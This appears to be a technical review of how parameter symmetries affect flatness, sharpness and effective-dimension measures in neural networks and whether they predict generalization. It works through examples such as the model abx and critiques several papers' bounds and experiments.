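This affects Dong and Cheng's main example, a network with squaring units. They define its symmetries as rescalings and reorderings of units, and their construction applies only where there are no other flat directions. With two or more squaring units, the rotation is another flat direction at every weight setting, so no setting meets the condition. They also describe the quotient as a set of symmetric matrices, which is correct once one divides out the rotations too.

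In other cases, only particular weights have the extra flat directions, as in Arjevani's ReLU networks with an always-on layer.

Finally, the quotient Hessian can have a zero eigenvalue even when no nearby weights are equally good. For example, the model f(x) = θ²x has no continuous symmetry. If the true slope is 0, its loss is ½θ⁴, which has zero curvature at θ = 0 but rises in both directions. The quotient Hessian can't distinguish this case from a direction in which the loss is constant.

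### Where the construction fails

The quotient is a smooth space only around weights where the orbits are well behaved, and in the model abx they are not well behaved at slope 0. The weights with ab = 0 form three orbits: the a axis without the origin, the b axis without the origin, and the origin. The origin is an orbit of dimension 0, while every other orbit has dimension 1. Each axis without the origin becomes a single point in the quotient. A hyperbola ab = ε with small ε passes close to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every neighbourhood of one of these points overlaps every neighbourhood of the other, and no ordinary notion of distance can separate them. The inner product da²/a² + db²/b² is also undefined at slope 0, since it divides by zero.

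In a ReLU network, dead and duplicate units cause the same trouble. If all of a unit's weights are zero, rescaling doesn't move them, so the orbit loses a dimension. If only its outgoing weight is zero, the orbit keeps its dimension, but changes to the incoming weights no longer affect the output to first order. In the 220-weight network, such a unit contributes 1 to the rank instead of 10, leaving nine zeros that don't come from rescaling.

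Two units with identical incoming weights together contribute 10 to the rank instead of 20. Their rescaling orbits still have the usual dimension, but swapping the units doesn't change their incoming weights. If their outgoing weights are also equal, the swap leaves the whole parameter setting unchanged. Treating the two orders as the same point then creates a fold in the quotient, much as identifying (u, v) with (v, u) folds the plane along its diagonal.

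Dong and Cheng show that, for activations such as ReLU and under mild conditions, the weight space splits into finitely many smooth pieces. Within each piece, the orbits have constant dimension and the Jacobian has constant rank. One can study the geometry of each piece separately, but a single quotient Hessian doesn't describe the geometry where they meet.

*Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that the quotient is smooth for generic weights in transformers with GELU activations. But training may not end at generic weights. For instance, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights of a unit that has stopped contributing to the output. Da Silva and colleagues assume that the matrices in each attention head have full rank, and they add a small constant to GᵀG in case a trained matrix is nearly rank-deficient. They report that the constant does not affect their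 results as long as it is small enough.

### Does corrected flatness predict generalization?

Dinh and colleagues show that someone could inflate the sharpness of a minimum, but they don't show that ordinary training does so. If similar training runs end at similar places on their orbits, uncorrected curvature could still be informative.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a correction that multiplies the curvature for one layer's weights by the squared length of those weights. In the model abx, the curvature for a alone is b², and multiplying it by a² gives (ab)². Adding the same quantity for b gives 2(ab)², which equals the quotient curvature under the metric da²/a² + db²/b².

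Petzka and colleagues trained 144 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying the batch size and the initial weights. The corrected measure for the last hidden layer had a correlation of up to 0.91 with the generalization gap. They then rescaled the layers of every network by random factors between 5 and 25. The uncorrected measures lost most of their correlation, while the corrected ones didn't change. The correction handles the rescaling of whole layers but not of individual units, for which they propose separate measures.

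Results for larger models were less encouraging. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied adaptive sharpness in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in the loss when each weight can move by an amount proportional to its size. In their experiments, mostly on transformers, it didn't correlate well with generalization and correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate.

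Da Silva and colleagues suspected the attention symmetries were the cause. Adaptive sharpness accounts for rescaling, but an attention head also has rotational symmetry. Suppose a row of the query matrix is (1, 0). Adaptive sharpness scales each weight's allowed movement by its size, so the second weight can't move at all. Rotating the queries and keys together by 45 degrees turns the row into (0.71, 0.71). Both weights can then move, although the head computes the same function.

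Their replacement, **geodesic sharpness**, is the largest rise in the loss along paths of limited length that start across the orbit and are straight according to the chosen inner product. In the model abx with da²/a² + db²/b², these paths multiply both weights by the same factor e^B. With B at most 0.1, the slope can rise from 1 to e^0.2, or about 1.22. Adaptive sharpness approximates these paths to first order with ordinary straight lines, which raise the slope to 1.1², or 1.21. No exact formula for the paths is known for attention heads, so da Silva and colleagues add a second-order correction to the straight line. They use geodesic sharpness for attention weights and adaptive sharpness for the rest of the network.

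They compared the measures on three sets of trained models:

- 50 diagonal linear networks, which predict with the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ, on synthetic data with 200 inputs.
- 72 versions of the vision transformer CLIP ViT-B/32, which other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen settings.
- 35 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

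For each set, they computed Kendall's τ between sharpness and the generalization gap. τ is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, da²/a² + db²/b² | Geodesic, b²da² + a²db² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
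| BERT on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

(For attention weights, the last two columns use the matrix versions of these inner products.)

The correction strengthened the association in every case, and both inner products gave similar results. The ImageNet result is the most convincing, since a τ of −0.71 means the sharper model had the smaller gap in about 85% of pairs. The BERT evidence is weaker. Its τ values of 0.28 and 0.38 are probably not due to chance, since τ would typically differ from zero by about 0.12 for 35 independent models with no real association, but the models' gaps differed very little.

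The signs of the correlations between sharpness and generalization are a bigger problem for the flat-minimum hypothesis. The sharpest models generalized best on ImageNet and in the diagonal networks, while the flattest generalized best on MNLI. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows in advance which sign to expect, which limits the measure's usefulness as a predictor.

The measure may also reflect things other than curvature. Unless a network is exactly at a minimum, a short step changes the loss mainly through the gradient. For diagonal networks with uncorrelated inputs, da Silva and colleagues calculate that geodesic sharpness under the metric b²da² + a²db² is proportional to the distance between the learned coefficients and the least-squares ones, which measures how closely the network has fitted its data. The ImageNet models also differed in their training settings,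 which adaptive sharpness is known to correlate with, so the correlation with generalization doesn't show that low or high curvature causes good generalization.

### From quotient curvature to a bound on test error

Miyagawa's theoretical paper *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines quotient flatness, F, as the sum of the quotient Hessian's eigenvalues at an exact fit with squared error. Despite the name, a larger F means a sharper minimum. F also equals the squared length of the output's gradient on the quotient, averaged over the training examples.

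Miyagawa first proves that stable training limits F. Near the minimum, a gradient step with step size η on a random batch of B examples multiplies the displacement from the minimum by I − ηA, where A is the batch's own quotient Hessian. Suppose that such a step doesn't increase the average squared displacement in any direction. Adding up the condition over all directions gives

η × average trace of A² ≤ 2F

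For batch size B and step size η, the average trace of A² is at least F²/B, so F is at most 2B/η. With batches of five examples and a step size of 0.1, F is at most 100. Miyagawa tried 27 combinations of step size and batch size on a small ReLU network, and all 11 stable ones satisfied the bound.

However, the steps in this theorem follow the gradient defined by the quotient's inner product, which ordinary training does not. For the model abx with a single example and step size η = 0.5, gradient descent on the quotient is stable everywhere on the orbit with slope ab = 1, where the curvature is 2. Ordinary gradient descent with the same step size is unstable at (a, b) = (10, 0.1) on that orbit, where the largest stable step size is 0.02. The bound therefore doesn't directly explain why ordinary training would prefer minima that are flat on the quotient.

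The second half of the argument connects F to test error. A small F limits how fast the network's output changes as the input moves away from a training example. If most new inputs lie close to training examples, the network can't be far wrong on them. Under several assumptions, Miyagawa bounds the average squared error on new inputs by

2νε²(CF + K²) + 4M²δ

Here δ is the share of new inputs that lie farther than ε from every training example, and ν measures how unevenly the remaining new inputs are spread among the training examples. K limits how steep the true function is, and M limits the size of the outputs. C depends on the first layer's weights and on the inner product. Doubling every length on the quotient would divide F by four and multiply C by four, so F is meaningful for generalization only together with C.

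In Miyagawa's test, 28 of the 32 small networks reached an exact fit, and the bound held for all 28, but the test was easy. The 25 training inputs lay on the unit sphere in four dimensions, and every new input was within 0.15 of a training input. If the new inputs had come from the whole sphere, less than 2% would have been that close. The gap between training inputs usually grows with the number of input dimensions, so δ could be near 1 for ordinary images. Miyagawa also notes that the exact formula for F fails with cross-entropy and that the evidence doesn't extend to deep networks.

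### Good networks at sharp minima

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) provide evidence against treating flatness as a general sign of quality. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, with and without weight decay, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and sharpness-aware minimization, a method designed to find flat minima. Rescaling whole layers doesn't change two of their sharpness measures, so the simplest form of the objection by Dinh and colleagues doesn't apply to those two. However, these measures don't account for the full attention symmetries.

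The networks trained with these techniques, even those trained with sharpness-aware minimization, often ended at sharper minima than the plain ones but generalized better. They also tended to be more robust to corrupted images and to give more accurate confidence estimates. Flatter minima went with smaller generalization gaps among the plain networks, but not among networks trained with both augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization. A correlation between sharpness and generalization within one training recipe therefore doesn't justify using sharpness to compare networks trained with different recipes.

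Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness partly reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In simple two-class problems, they moved the classes closer together, which forced the network to learn a tighter boundary. The minima became sharper even when the network classified every new example correctly.

The model abx behaves similarly under the metric da²/a² + db²/b². An exact fit to a true slope of 1 has curvature 2, and an exact fit to a true slope of 6 has curvature 72. Both networks predict new inputs perfectly, and the second is sharper because its target is steeper.

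## How many directions matter for a given amount of data?

The rank of the Hessian gives a direction with curvature 0.01 the same weight as one with curvature 100. A cutoff can exclude the weaker direction, but large networks often have eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude without a clear gap, so the count depends largely on the cutoff.

The amount of data provides a less arbitrary scale for judging which directions matter. The curvature of the total loss grows in proportion to the number of examples, so ten million examples may tightly constrain a direction that ten examples barely constrain.

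### Weighing the data against a prior

Suppose that, before any data arrive, each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/α. This distribution is the prior. The data then contribute a loss, the negative log-likelihood summed over the examples. Let λ be its curvature along one eigenvector of the Hessian, w the position along that eigenvector, and ŵ the position that fits the data best. The two terms add up to

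½λ(w − ŵ)² + ½αw²

The minimum is at w = ŵ · λ/(λ + α), so the data pull the estimate a fraction λ/(λ + α) of the way from the prior's centre to the best fit. The variance along this direction falls from 1/α to 1/(λ + α), which is a reduction by the same fraction. The fraction is ½ when λ = α and close to 1 when the data outweigh the prior. Adding up the fractions gives the Gull–MacKay count:

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

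This is the soft count from earlier sections. Gull introduced it for image reconstruction in 1989, and MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. For the eigenvalues 100, 1, 0.01 and 0 with α = 1, the count is 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01 + 0 = 1.50.

More data of the same kind multiply every eigenvalue by the same factor:

| Amount of data | Eigenvalues | Count with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 1, 0.01, 0 | 1.50 |
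| 100 times as much | 10,000, 100, 1, 0 | 2.49 |
| 10,000 times as much | 1,000,000, 10,000, 100, 0 | 2.99 |

Dividing α by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the data by 100. Each positive eigenvalue contributes less than 1 and each zero contributes nothing, so the count never exceeds the rank. As α shrinks, each positive eigenvalue's contribution approaches 1, so the count approaches the rank. Maddox and colleagues show that the difference between the rank and the count can be computed with the same formula, by replacing each positive eigenvalue with its inverse and α with 1/α. In the example, the inverses are 0.01, 1 and 100, which give 1.50, equal to the rank of 3 minus the original count of 1.50.

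These properties require that no eigenvalue is negative. For the model abx at weights (1, 1) with a true slope of 6, the eigenvalues are 5 and −3, and the formula with α = 1 gives 2.33 effective parameters, more than the model's two weights. Away from a minimum, the Gauss–Newton matrix is safer to use in the formula. The derivation also treats the loss as quadratic, which is exact for linear regression but an approximation for a network.

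In linear regression, the count is directly related to prediction error. Maddox and colleagues restate a theorem of Dobriban and Wager (2018) for the case where the noise has variance 1 and the true coefficients come from the prior. The expected squared error on fresh labels for the same n inputs is then 1 + (count)/n. With 1,000 examples and a count of 50, the expected error is 1.05, of which 1 is unavoidable noise. No such theorem covers deep networks, so the evidence there is experimental.

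### The count and double descent

Maddox and colleagues first tested whether moving the weights along low-curvature directions leaves a trained network's predictions unchanged. They trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points from a two-dimensional spiral. Moving the weight vector by half its length along random combinations of the 500 flattest eigenvectors changed none of the predicted labels. A move about a hundred times smaller along the three sharpest eigenvectors visibly changed the boundary between the classes. In a convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters, moves orthogonal to the 200 sharpest eigenvectors left more than 99% of both training and test classifications unchanged.

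They then trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, at different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. As the width grew, the test loss fell, rose and fell again. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss near zero, the count fell along with the test loss, although the number of weights kept growing. Narrower networks also had low counts, because they could not fit the data. A low count therefore suggests a low test loss only when comparing networks with similarly low training loss.

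The table gives correlations across networks with a training loss below 0.1. The comparison measure is the path-norm. To compute it, one squares every weight, sets every input to 1, sums the network's outputs, and takes the square root of the sum.

| Networks trained on CIFAR-100 | Count and test loss | Log path-norm and test loss | Count and generalization gap | Log path-norm and generalization gap |
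|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, varying width | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| The same, with 20% of labels corrupted | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Convolutional networks, varying width and depth | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The correlations are high, but the logarithm of the path-norm, which uses no curvature, did as well or better in most comparisons. In the first two rows, only the width varies, so any quantity that falls steadily with width would correlate with test loss in the second descent. The third row is better evidence because width and depth vary separately.

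Maddox and colleagues computed the ResNet18 counts from only about 100 eigenvalues, so the counts could not exceed about 100. They estimated these eigenvalues with the Lanczos method, an iterative algorithm that finds the largest eigenvalues without storing the whole Hessian. Experiments on clustered data found about one outlying eigenvalue per class, so for a dataset with 100 classes, the hundred largest may include little besides the outliers. Maddox and colleagues argue that the omitted eigenvalues contribute negligibly, but a million eigenvalues of size α/1,000 would add about 1,000 to the count.

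As a check, they computed every eigenvalue for networks with at most about 6,000 parameters. The test loss and the count both showed double descent when the depth varied, but neither did when the width varied. These results support the idea that the count follows test loss, but they can't show how much the truncated ResNet18 counts left out.

### The rescaling objection

Rescaling the weights changes both the eigenvalues and the count. Take the model abx with one example, x = 1 with label 1, and set α = 1. At weights (a, b) = (1, 1), the positive eigenvalue is 2 and contributes 0.67 to the count. At (10, 0.1), it is about 100 and contributes 0.99.

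Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem, so they compare only models with the same parameterization, as people usually do. This excludes comparing a network with a version of itself rewritten in other coordinates, but the example still applies because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two settings of the same two weights.

A better defence relies on the prior, but it fails for weights followed by batch normalization, which ResNet18 uses. A Gaussian prior acts like weight decay. Among the settings with slope 1, the penalty a² + b² is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the count is 0.67, so the ambiguity disappears if training reliably finds these balanced settings. Batch normalization, however, cancels the overall scale of the preceding weights. Shrinking them therefore always lowers the penalty without changing the function, and no setting on the orbit minimizes it.

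We can also transform the prior along with the weights. Going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) multiplies a by 10 and divides b by 10, so the prior variances change from 1 and 1 to 100 and 0.01. If A is the inverse of the prior's covariance matrix, the general count is the trace of H(H + A)⁻¹, and with the transformed prior it is 0.67 at both settings. However, we still have to choose where on the orbit the prior has equal variances, which is the same freedom as choosing an inner product for the quotient space.

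### From description length to dimension

A different family of counts starts from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. For a well-behaved model with p parameters and n examples, the part of the description length that measures the model's complexity is approximately

(p/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √det F(θ) dθ

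where F is the Fisher matrix for one example. The first term is nearly the BIC penalty. The second is the logarithm of the volume of weight space when the Fisher matrix measures lengths, so that a step is long if it changes the predictions a lot. If the model has a continuous symmetry, det F is zero almost everywhere and the formula breaks down.

Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, combine the two terms into one count. With n examples, one can distinguish weight settings only if their Fisher distance is at least about 1/√n, so Berezniuk and colleagues cover weight space with boxes of roughly that size. If weight space is a unit cube and F is constant with eigenvalues fᵢ, then direction i is √(κfᵢ) boxes long, where κ = n/(2π), or one box long if this is less than 1. The total number of boxes is approximately the product of √(1 +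 κfᵢ) over all directions.

A shape of dimension D needs about (1/ε)^D boxes of side ε. Taking logarithms, with ε = 1/√κ, gives the definition:

D = 2 log(average of √det(I + κF̂)) / log κ

The average is over a chosen region of weight space. F̂ is F rescaled by a constant so that its average trace is p. When F is constant over the region, direction i contributes log(1 + κf̂ᵢ)/log κ, where f̂ᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue of F̂.

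This count approaches the rank much more slowly than the Gull–MacKay count. For the eigenvalues 100, 1, 0.01 and 0, the count is 1.66 at κ = 100, 1.97 at κ = 10,000 and 2.30 at κ = 1,000,000. It reaches 2.90 only when κ is about 10⁴². Berezniuk and colleagues also observed slow convergence in a network with 55 parameters, and they attribute it to the wide spread of the network's Fisher eigenvalues.

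A worse side effect of the normalization is that redundant parameters raise the count. For example, if a model predicts with the sum of its p parameters, its normalized Fisher matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, p, so D = log(1 + κp)/log κ. With κ = 100, which corresponds to about 628 examples, D is 1.00 for one parameter, 2.00 for 100 parameters and 3.00 for 10,000. All three models can represent only one number, and the Gull–MacKay count for each is below 1. The Fisher-volume count falls to 1 in the limit of infinite data, but a network with many redundant weights may need a lot of data to get close to that limit.

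### Averaging over all weights

In *The power of quantum neural networks*, Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2020) replace κ with γn/(2π log n), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1, to prove a generalization bound. They also show that, as n grows, the count approaches the largest rank of the Fisher matrix in the region. Berezniuk and colleagues obtained the limit p because they assumed the matrix has no zero eigenvalues.

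The bound requires the same assumption to hold at every weight setting, so it doesn't apply to any network with a continuous symmetry, including every ordinary ReLU network. Abbas and colleagues sketch an extension that divides weight space into small cells and bounds the error for the resulting discrete model.

Their experiments compare ordinary networks with quantum neural networks, quantum circuits with adjustable rotation angles. All the models had at most 100 parameters, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In the ordinary networks, a few Fisher eigenvalues were very large, but most were around 10⁻¹⁴, indistinguishable from zero. One type of quantum network had a more even spectrum and a higher count at every data size they tried. They interpret a higher count as greater expressive power, while Maddox and colleagues interpret a lower count as a simpler fit. Both interpretations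 are possible because the first count averages over weights before training and the second describes one trained network.

Averaging over weight space also makes the limit unrepresentative of most weights. In Grigsby and colleagues' experiments, only about 1% of random ReLU networks with five hidden layers of width 5 reached the maximum functional dimension. But the Fisher-volume count approaches that maximum in any region that contains such weights, apart from exceptional isolated cases. The determinant at those weights grows as a higher power of κ than elsewhere, so it eventually dominates the average.

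The same effect makes the average hard to estimate in a large network. If the logarithm of √det(I + κF̂) is 100 higher at one sampled setting than at the rest, that setting outweighs each of the others by a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

### The local version and random labels

A follow-up paper, *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (Abbas, Sutter and colleagues, 2021), points out that averaging over the whole region ignores training. Its local effective dimension uses the same formula but averages only over a ball of radius ε around the trained weights.

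The accompanying theorem bounds the probability that the generalization gap exceeds 4Mε/√κ anywhere in the ball. That probability is at most

c(1 + εΛ)^p · κ^(D/2) · exp(−16πM²ε² log n / (B²γ))

Here D is the local count, B is the range of the loss, M limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, Λ limits how fast the logarithm of the Fisher matrix changes, and c depends on p. The factor κ^(D/2) is roughly the number of boxes needed to cover the ball, and the exponential factor bounds the chance of a large gap in any one box.

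Abbas and colleagues evaluate the bound for a network with about 100,000 weights trained on MNIST. For n = 500,000, they list a local count of 23,474, a gap of 0.00132 and a right-hand side whose logarithm is −98,507, which would make the guarantee almost certain to hold. However, the formula doesn't give this value with their stated settings (γ = 0.003, ε = 1/√n and M = B = 1). With those settings, κ is about 18, so κ^(D/2) is about e³⁴⁰⁰⁰, while the exponential factor is only about e^(−0.44). The right-hand side is therefore far above 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

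A simpler check leads to the same conclusion. With n = 10 million, the table lists a gap of 0.00007. But even for a single fixed network, if the loss has range 1, chance alone can make the average loss over that many examples differ from the true average by about 0.00016. The theorem also treats the centre of the ball as fixed in advance, whereas training chooses it using the same examples. Like the 2020 bound, it assumes that the Fisher matrix has full rank everywhere.

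The experiments are more informative. They used networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and approximated the Fisher matrix with K-FAC, which splits it into one block per layer. As the networks grew, the generalization gap fell, and so did D/p, the local count divided by the number of weights p. This doesn't show that larger networks used fewer directions, because D/p can fall even when D rises. For example, if D rises from 5,000 to 8,000 while p rises from 10,000 to 40,000, D/p falls from 50% to 20%.

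The test with random labels avoids this problem because the number of weights stays fixed, at about 100,000 for MNIST and 10 million for CIFAR-10. Abbas and colleagues randomized between 20% and 100% of the training labels and trained until the loss reached zero, or for at most 600 passes through the data. Both the local count and the gap rose with the share of random labels. The researchers interpret this as more parameters becoming active to fit the noise.

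The training labels don't appear in the Fisher matrix, so they can affect the count only through the trained weights. Since the normalization fixes the average trace, a higher count at fixed p and n means the eigenvalues have become more even in size, not that overall curvature has increased. The finding is consistent with the rise in functional rank that Bona-Pellissier and colleagues observed with random labels, but neither study shows that the higher count causes the larger gap.

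### Two later variants

Datres, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Two-Scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models*, object that the earlier bounds exclude overparameterized models and that the earlier count requires the eigenvalues of the whole Fisher matrix at once. Their version mixes the parameter count with a Fisher-volume count, using a fraction ζ. With unlimited data it approaches

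ζp + (1 − ζ) × (largest Fisher rank)

Their generalization bound allows singular Fisher matrices but requires ζ to be at least ⅔. For a network with a million weights and a largest rank of 10,000, the limit is then at least 670,000, so most of the count comes from the raw number of weights. Their experiments use ζ = 0, which the bound doesn't cover.

They compared three networks with about 1,000 weights each on a forest-cover dataset with 54 inputs and seven classes. The network with a two-unit bottleneck had the lowest count, as they expected. Of the other two, the network with a single hidden layer had the higher count for larger boxes, and the one with three hidden layers had the higher count for smaller boxes. The training losses followed the same pattern, with the shallower network reaching the lower loss on 10,000 examples and the deeper one on 100,000. This prediction is interesting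 because the count requires no training, but it rests on a few small networks.

Datres and colleagues compute the count layer by layer by adding a little noise after every layer and using the joint distribution of all the layers' outputs. In the model abx, a can now be estimated from the hidden signal ax, and b from the output, so the Fisher rank is 2 instead of 1. Rescaling the two weights while keeping their product fixed now changes the modelled distribution, because it changes the hidden signal. The layerwise count therefore includes parameter changes that affect hidden activity but not the network's final output.

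*Fisher Width* (Vu, 2026) measures the size of a set of weight changes instead of counting boxes. It stretches the set along each Fisher eigenvector by the square root of the eigenvalue. The width is the average distance the stretched set extends in random directions. For a ball of radius r, the width is between 80% and 100% of r times the square root of the Fisher matrix's trace.

Dividing the trace by the largest eigenvalue gives a related count, which never exceeds the rank. For the eigenvalues 100, 1, 0.01 and 0, it is 1.01. A single large eigenvalue can make this count very small. With one eigenvalue of 1,000 and a thousand eigenvalues of 1, it is only 2, however much data there is, while the Gull–MacKay count with α = 0.01 is 991.

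Vu proves a generalization bound proportional to the width divided by √n, assuming the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues. Vu compares the bound with measured gaps only for softmax regression. All 28 average gaps lay below a line proportional to width/√n, but Vu chose the line's slope to fit the data. Vu also measured the width in logistic and ridge regression, but not in deep networks. The logistic regression results show why the overall size of a Fisher matrix is hard to interpret. The width of a unit ball rose from 0.1% of its Euclidean value without regularization to 29.5% with strong regularization. A classifier whose predicted probabilities are all close to 0 or 1 has a tiny Fisher matrix, since small weight changes barely affect those probabilities. The normalization in the Fisher-volume counts removes this effect but makes the counts sensitive to redundant weights.

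### Which counts survive a change of parameterization?

Consider two copies of the abx model side by side, f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, with one training example for each slope and both true slopes equal to 1. Rescaling the second pair of weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) changes the two positive eigenvalues from 2 and 2 to 2 and about 100, but leaves the function unchanged. The counts respond as follows:

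| Count | Both pairs at (1, 1) | Second pair at (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2 | 2 |
| Gull–MacKay, α = 1 | 1.33 | 1.66 |
| Gull–MacKay, with the prior transformed too | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Local effective dimension in a very small ball, κ = 100 | 2.30 | 1.77 |
| Trace divided by largest eigenvalue | 2.00 | 1.02 |

The same rescaling raises the Gull–MacKay count and lowers the local effective dimension, because the count depends on the eigenvalues' absolute sizes, while the dimension depends only on their relative sizes. Abbas and colleagues list scale invariance as an advantage of the local effective dimension, but its normalization cancels only a constant that multiplies the whole Fisher matrix, not a rescaling that affects some weights more than others.

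The global Fisher-volume count uses an average over a region of parameter space, so rescaling one trained network doesn't affect it. The count does depend on the region chosen. It also depends on the units of each weight, because the identity matrix in det(I + κF̂) stays the same when the coordinates change. Only its infinite-data limit, the largest Fisher rank, is independent of the coordinates, provided the region changes with them.

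Vu notes that Fisher width stays the same under a smooth change of coordinates if the set of weight changes is transformed along with the Fisher matrix. If the set is instead a ball of the same radius at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the single abx model, the width is about seven times larger at the second setting.

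## How many degrees of freedom do a network's predictions use?

The statistical definition of degrees of freedom avoids the rescaling problem because it uses only the training labels and the model's predictions, not the weights.

Suppose the training set has n fixed inputs, and the label for input i is yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ. Here μᵢ is the true value and εᵢ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance σ². Training turns the labels into fitted values ŷᵢ, which are the model's predictions on the same inputs. The degrees of freedom are

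df = Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) / σ²

The covariance is positive when a fitted value tends to follow the noise in its own label. A model that ignores the labels has 0 degrees of freedom. A model that predicts the average label everywhere has 1, because each of the n labels has weight 1/n in its own prediction and these weights sum to 1. A model that reproduces every label has n.

The definition comes from Efron, who showed in 1986 that it determines the gap between test and training error. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give a short proof. Let yᵢ* be a fresh label for the same input. Adding and subtracting μᵢ inside each square gives

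E(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The fresh noise is independent of the fitted value, so the first line has no covariance term. Subtracting the second line from the first and averaging over the examples gives a gap of 2σ²df/n. With 1,000 examples, noise of variance 1 and 50 degrees of freedom, the training error is on average 0.1 lower than the error on fresh labels. This holds for any fitting method, but only for fresh labels at the training inputs.

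### Ridge regression with three singular values

Many methods are linear smoothers, which predict with weighted sums of the labels, ŷ = Sy, where the matrix S does not depend on y. The covariance of yᵢ with its own prediction is then σ²Sᵢᵢ, so the degrees of freedom equal the trace of S, the sum of its diagonal entries. For ordinary least squares with p independent features, S is a projection onto a p-dimensional space, and its trace is p.

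Ridge regression adds a penalty of α times the sum of squared coefficients to the squared error. If X is the matrix of inputs, then S = X(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀ. In the direction that belongs to a singular value d of X, the fit keeps a fraction d²/(d² + α) of the labels' variation. For singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, the fractions are:

| α | d = 10 | d = 1 | d = 0.1 | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
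| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

These totals are the Gull–MacKay counts for eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01. For a deep network, the two counts generally differ.

### A property of the training procedure

Degrees of freedom describe a fitting procedure on a given kind of data, not a point in weight space. Stopping training early changes them even if the model and data stay the same. For example, we can fit the same three-feature regression without a penalty, using gradient descent from zero on half the summed squared error with a step size of 0.01. After t steps, the fit keeps a fraction 1 − (1 − 0.01d²)ᵗ in each direction. These fractions add up to 1.64 degrees of freedom after 100 steps and 2.63 after 10,000.

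Parameter symmetries don't directly affect the number of degrees of freedom. The model abx has two weights, a and b, but it makes the same predictions at (2, 3) and (1, 6), and fitting its slope by least squares uses only one degree of freedom.

Symmetries can indirectly affect the degrees of freedom if the training procedure favors some points on an orbit. Suppose we add weight decay of γ/2 times (a² + b²). Among all weights with slope s, the smallest penalty is γ|s|. The best fit therefore has the same slope as the lasso, a regression method that penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients and sets some of them exactly to zero. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani prove in *On the “degrees of freedom” of the lasso* that the number of nonzero coefficients is an unbiased estimate of the lasso's degrees of freedom. A diagonal linear network with 200 inputs has 400 weights, but if its best fit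 under weight decay has 12 nonzero slopes, the estimate is 12.

### Estimating the count by retraining

A deep network has no fixed matrix S. But if the noise is Gaussian and the fitted values change smoothly with the labels, Stein's lemma gives the degrees of freedom as the expected value of Σ ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) describes this formula as the basis for many estimates of prediction error.

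Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to classifiers with sigmoid activations. They represented each label as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and trained the network. Then they added Gaussian noise b, scaled by 10⁻⁵, to all these vectors at once and trained again with the same initial weights and batches. To estimate the degrees of freedom, they multiplied the change in each predicted probability by the matching entry of b, added up the products and divided by 10⁻⁵.

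Perturbing every label at once works because the entries of b are independent. If S is now the matrix of derivatives, the estimate is bᵀSb, and its cross terms average to zero, leaving the trace of S. For a method like ridge regression, the standard deviation of one estimate is at most √(2df), or about 45 when there are 1,000 degrees of freedom. Gao and Jojic found that one perturbed run was enough.

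Gao and Jojic's smallest network learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The network had nine parameters, but every trained version had 4 degrees of freedom. They attribute this to symmetry and to weights that move together. A simpler explanation is that the data contain only four distinct inputs. Any network that can fit every possible labeling of those four inputs has 4 degrees of freedom on these data, however many weights it has.

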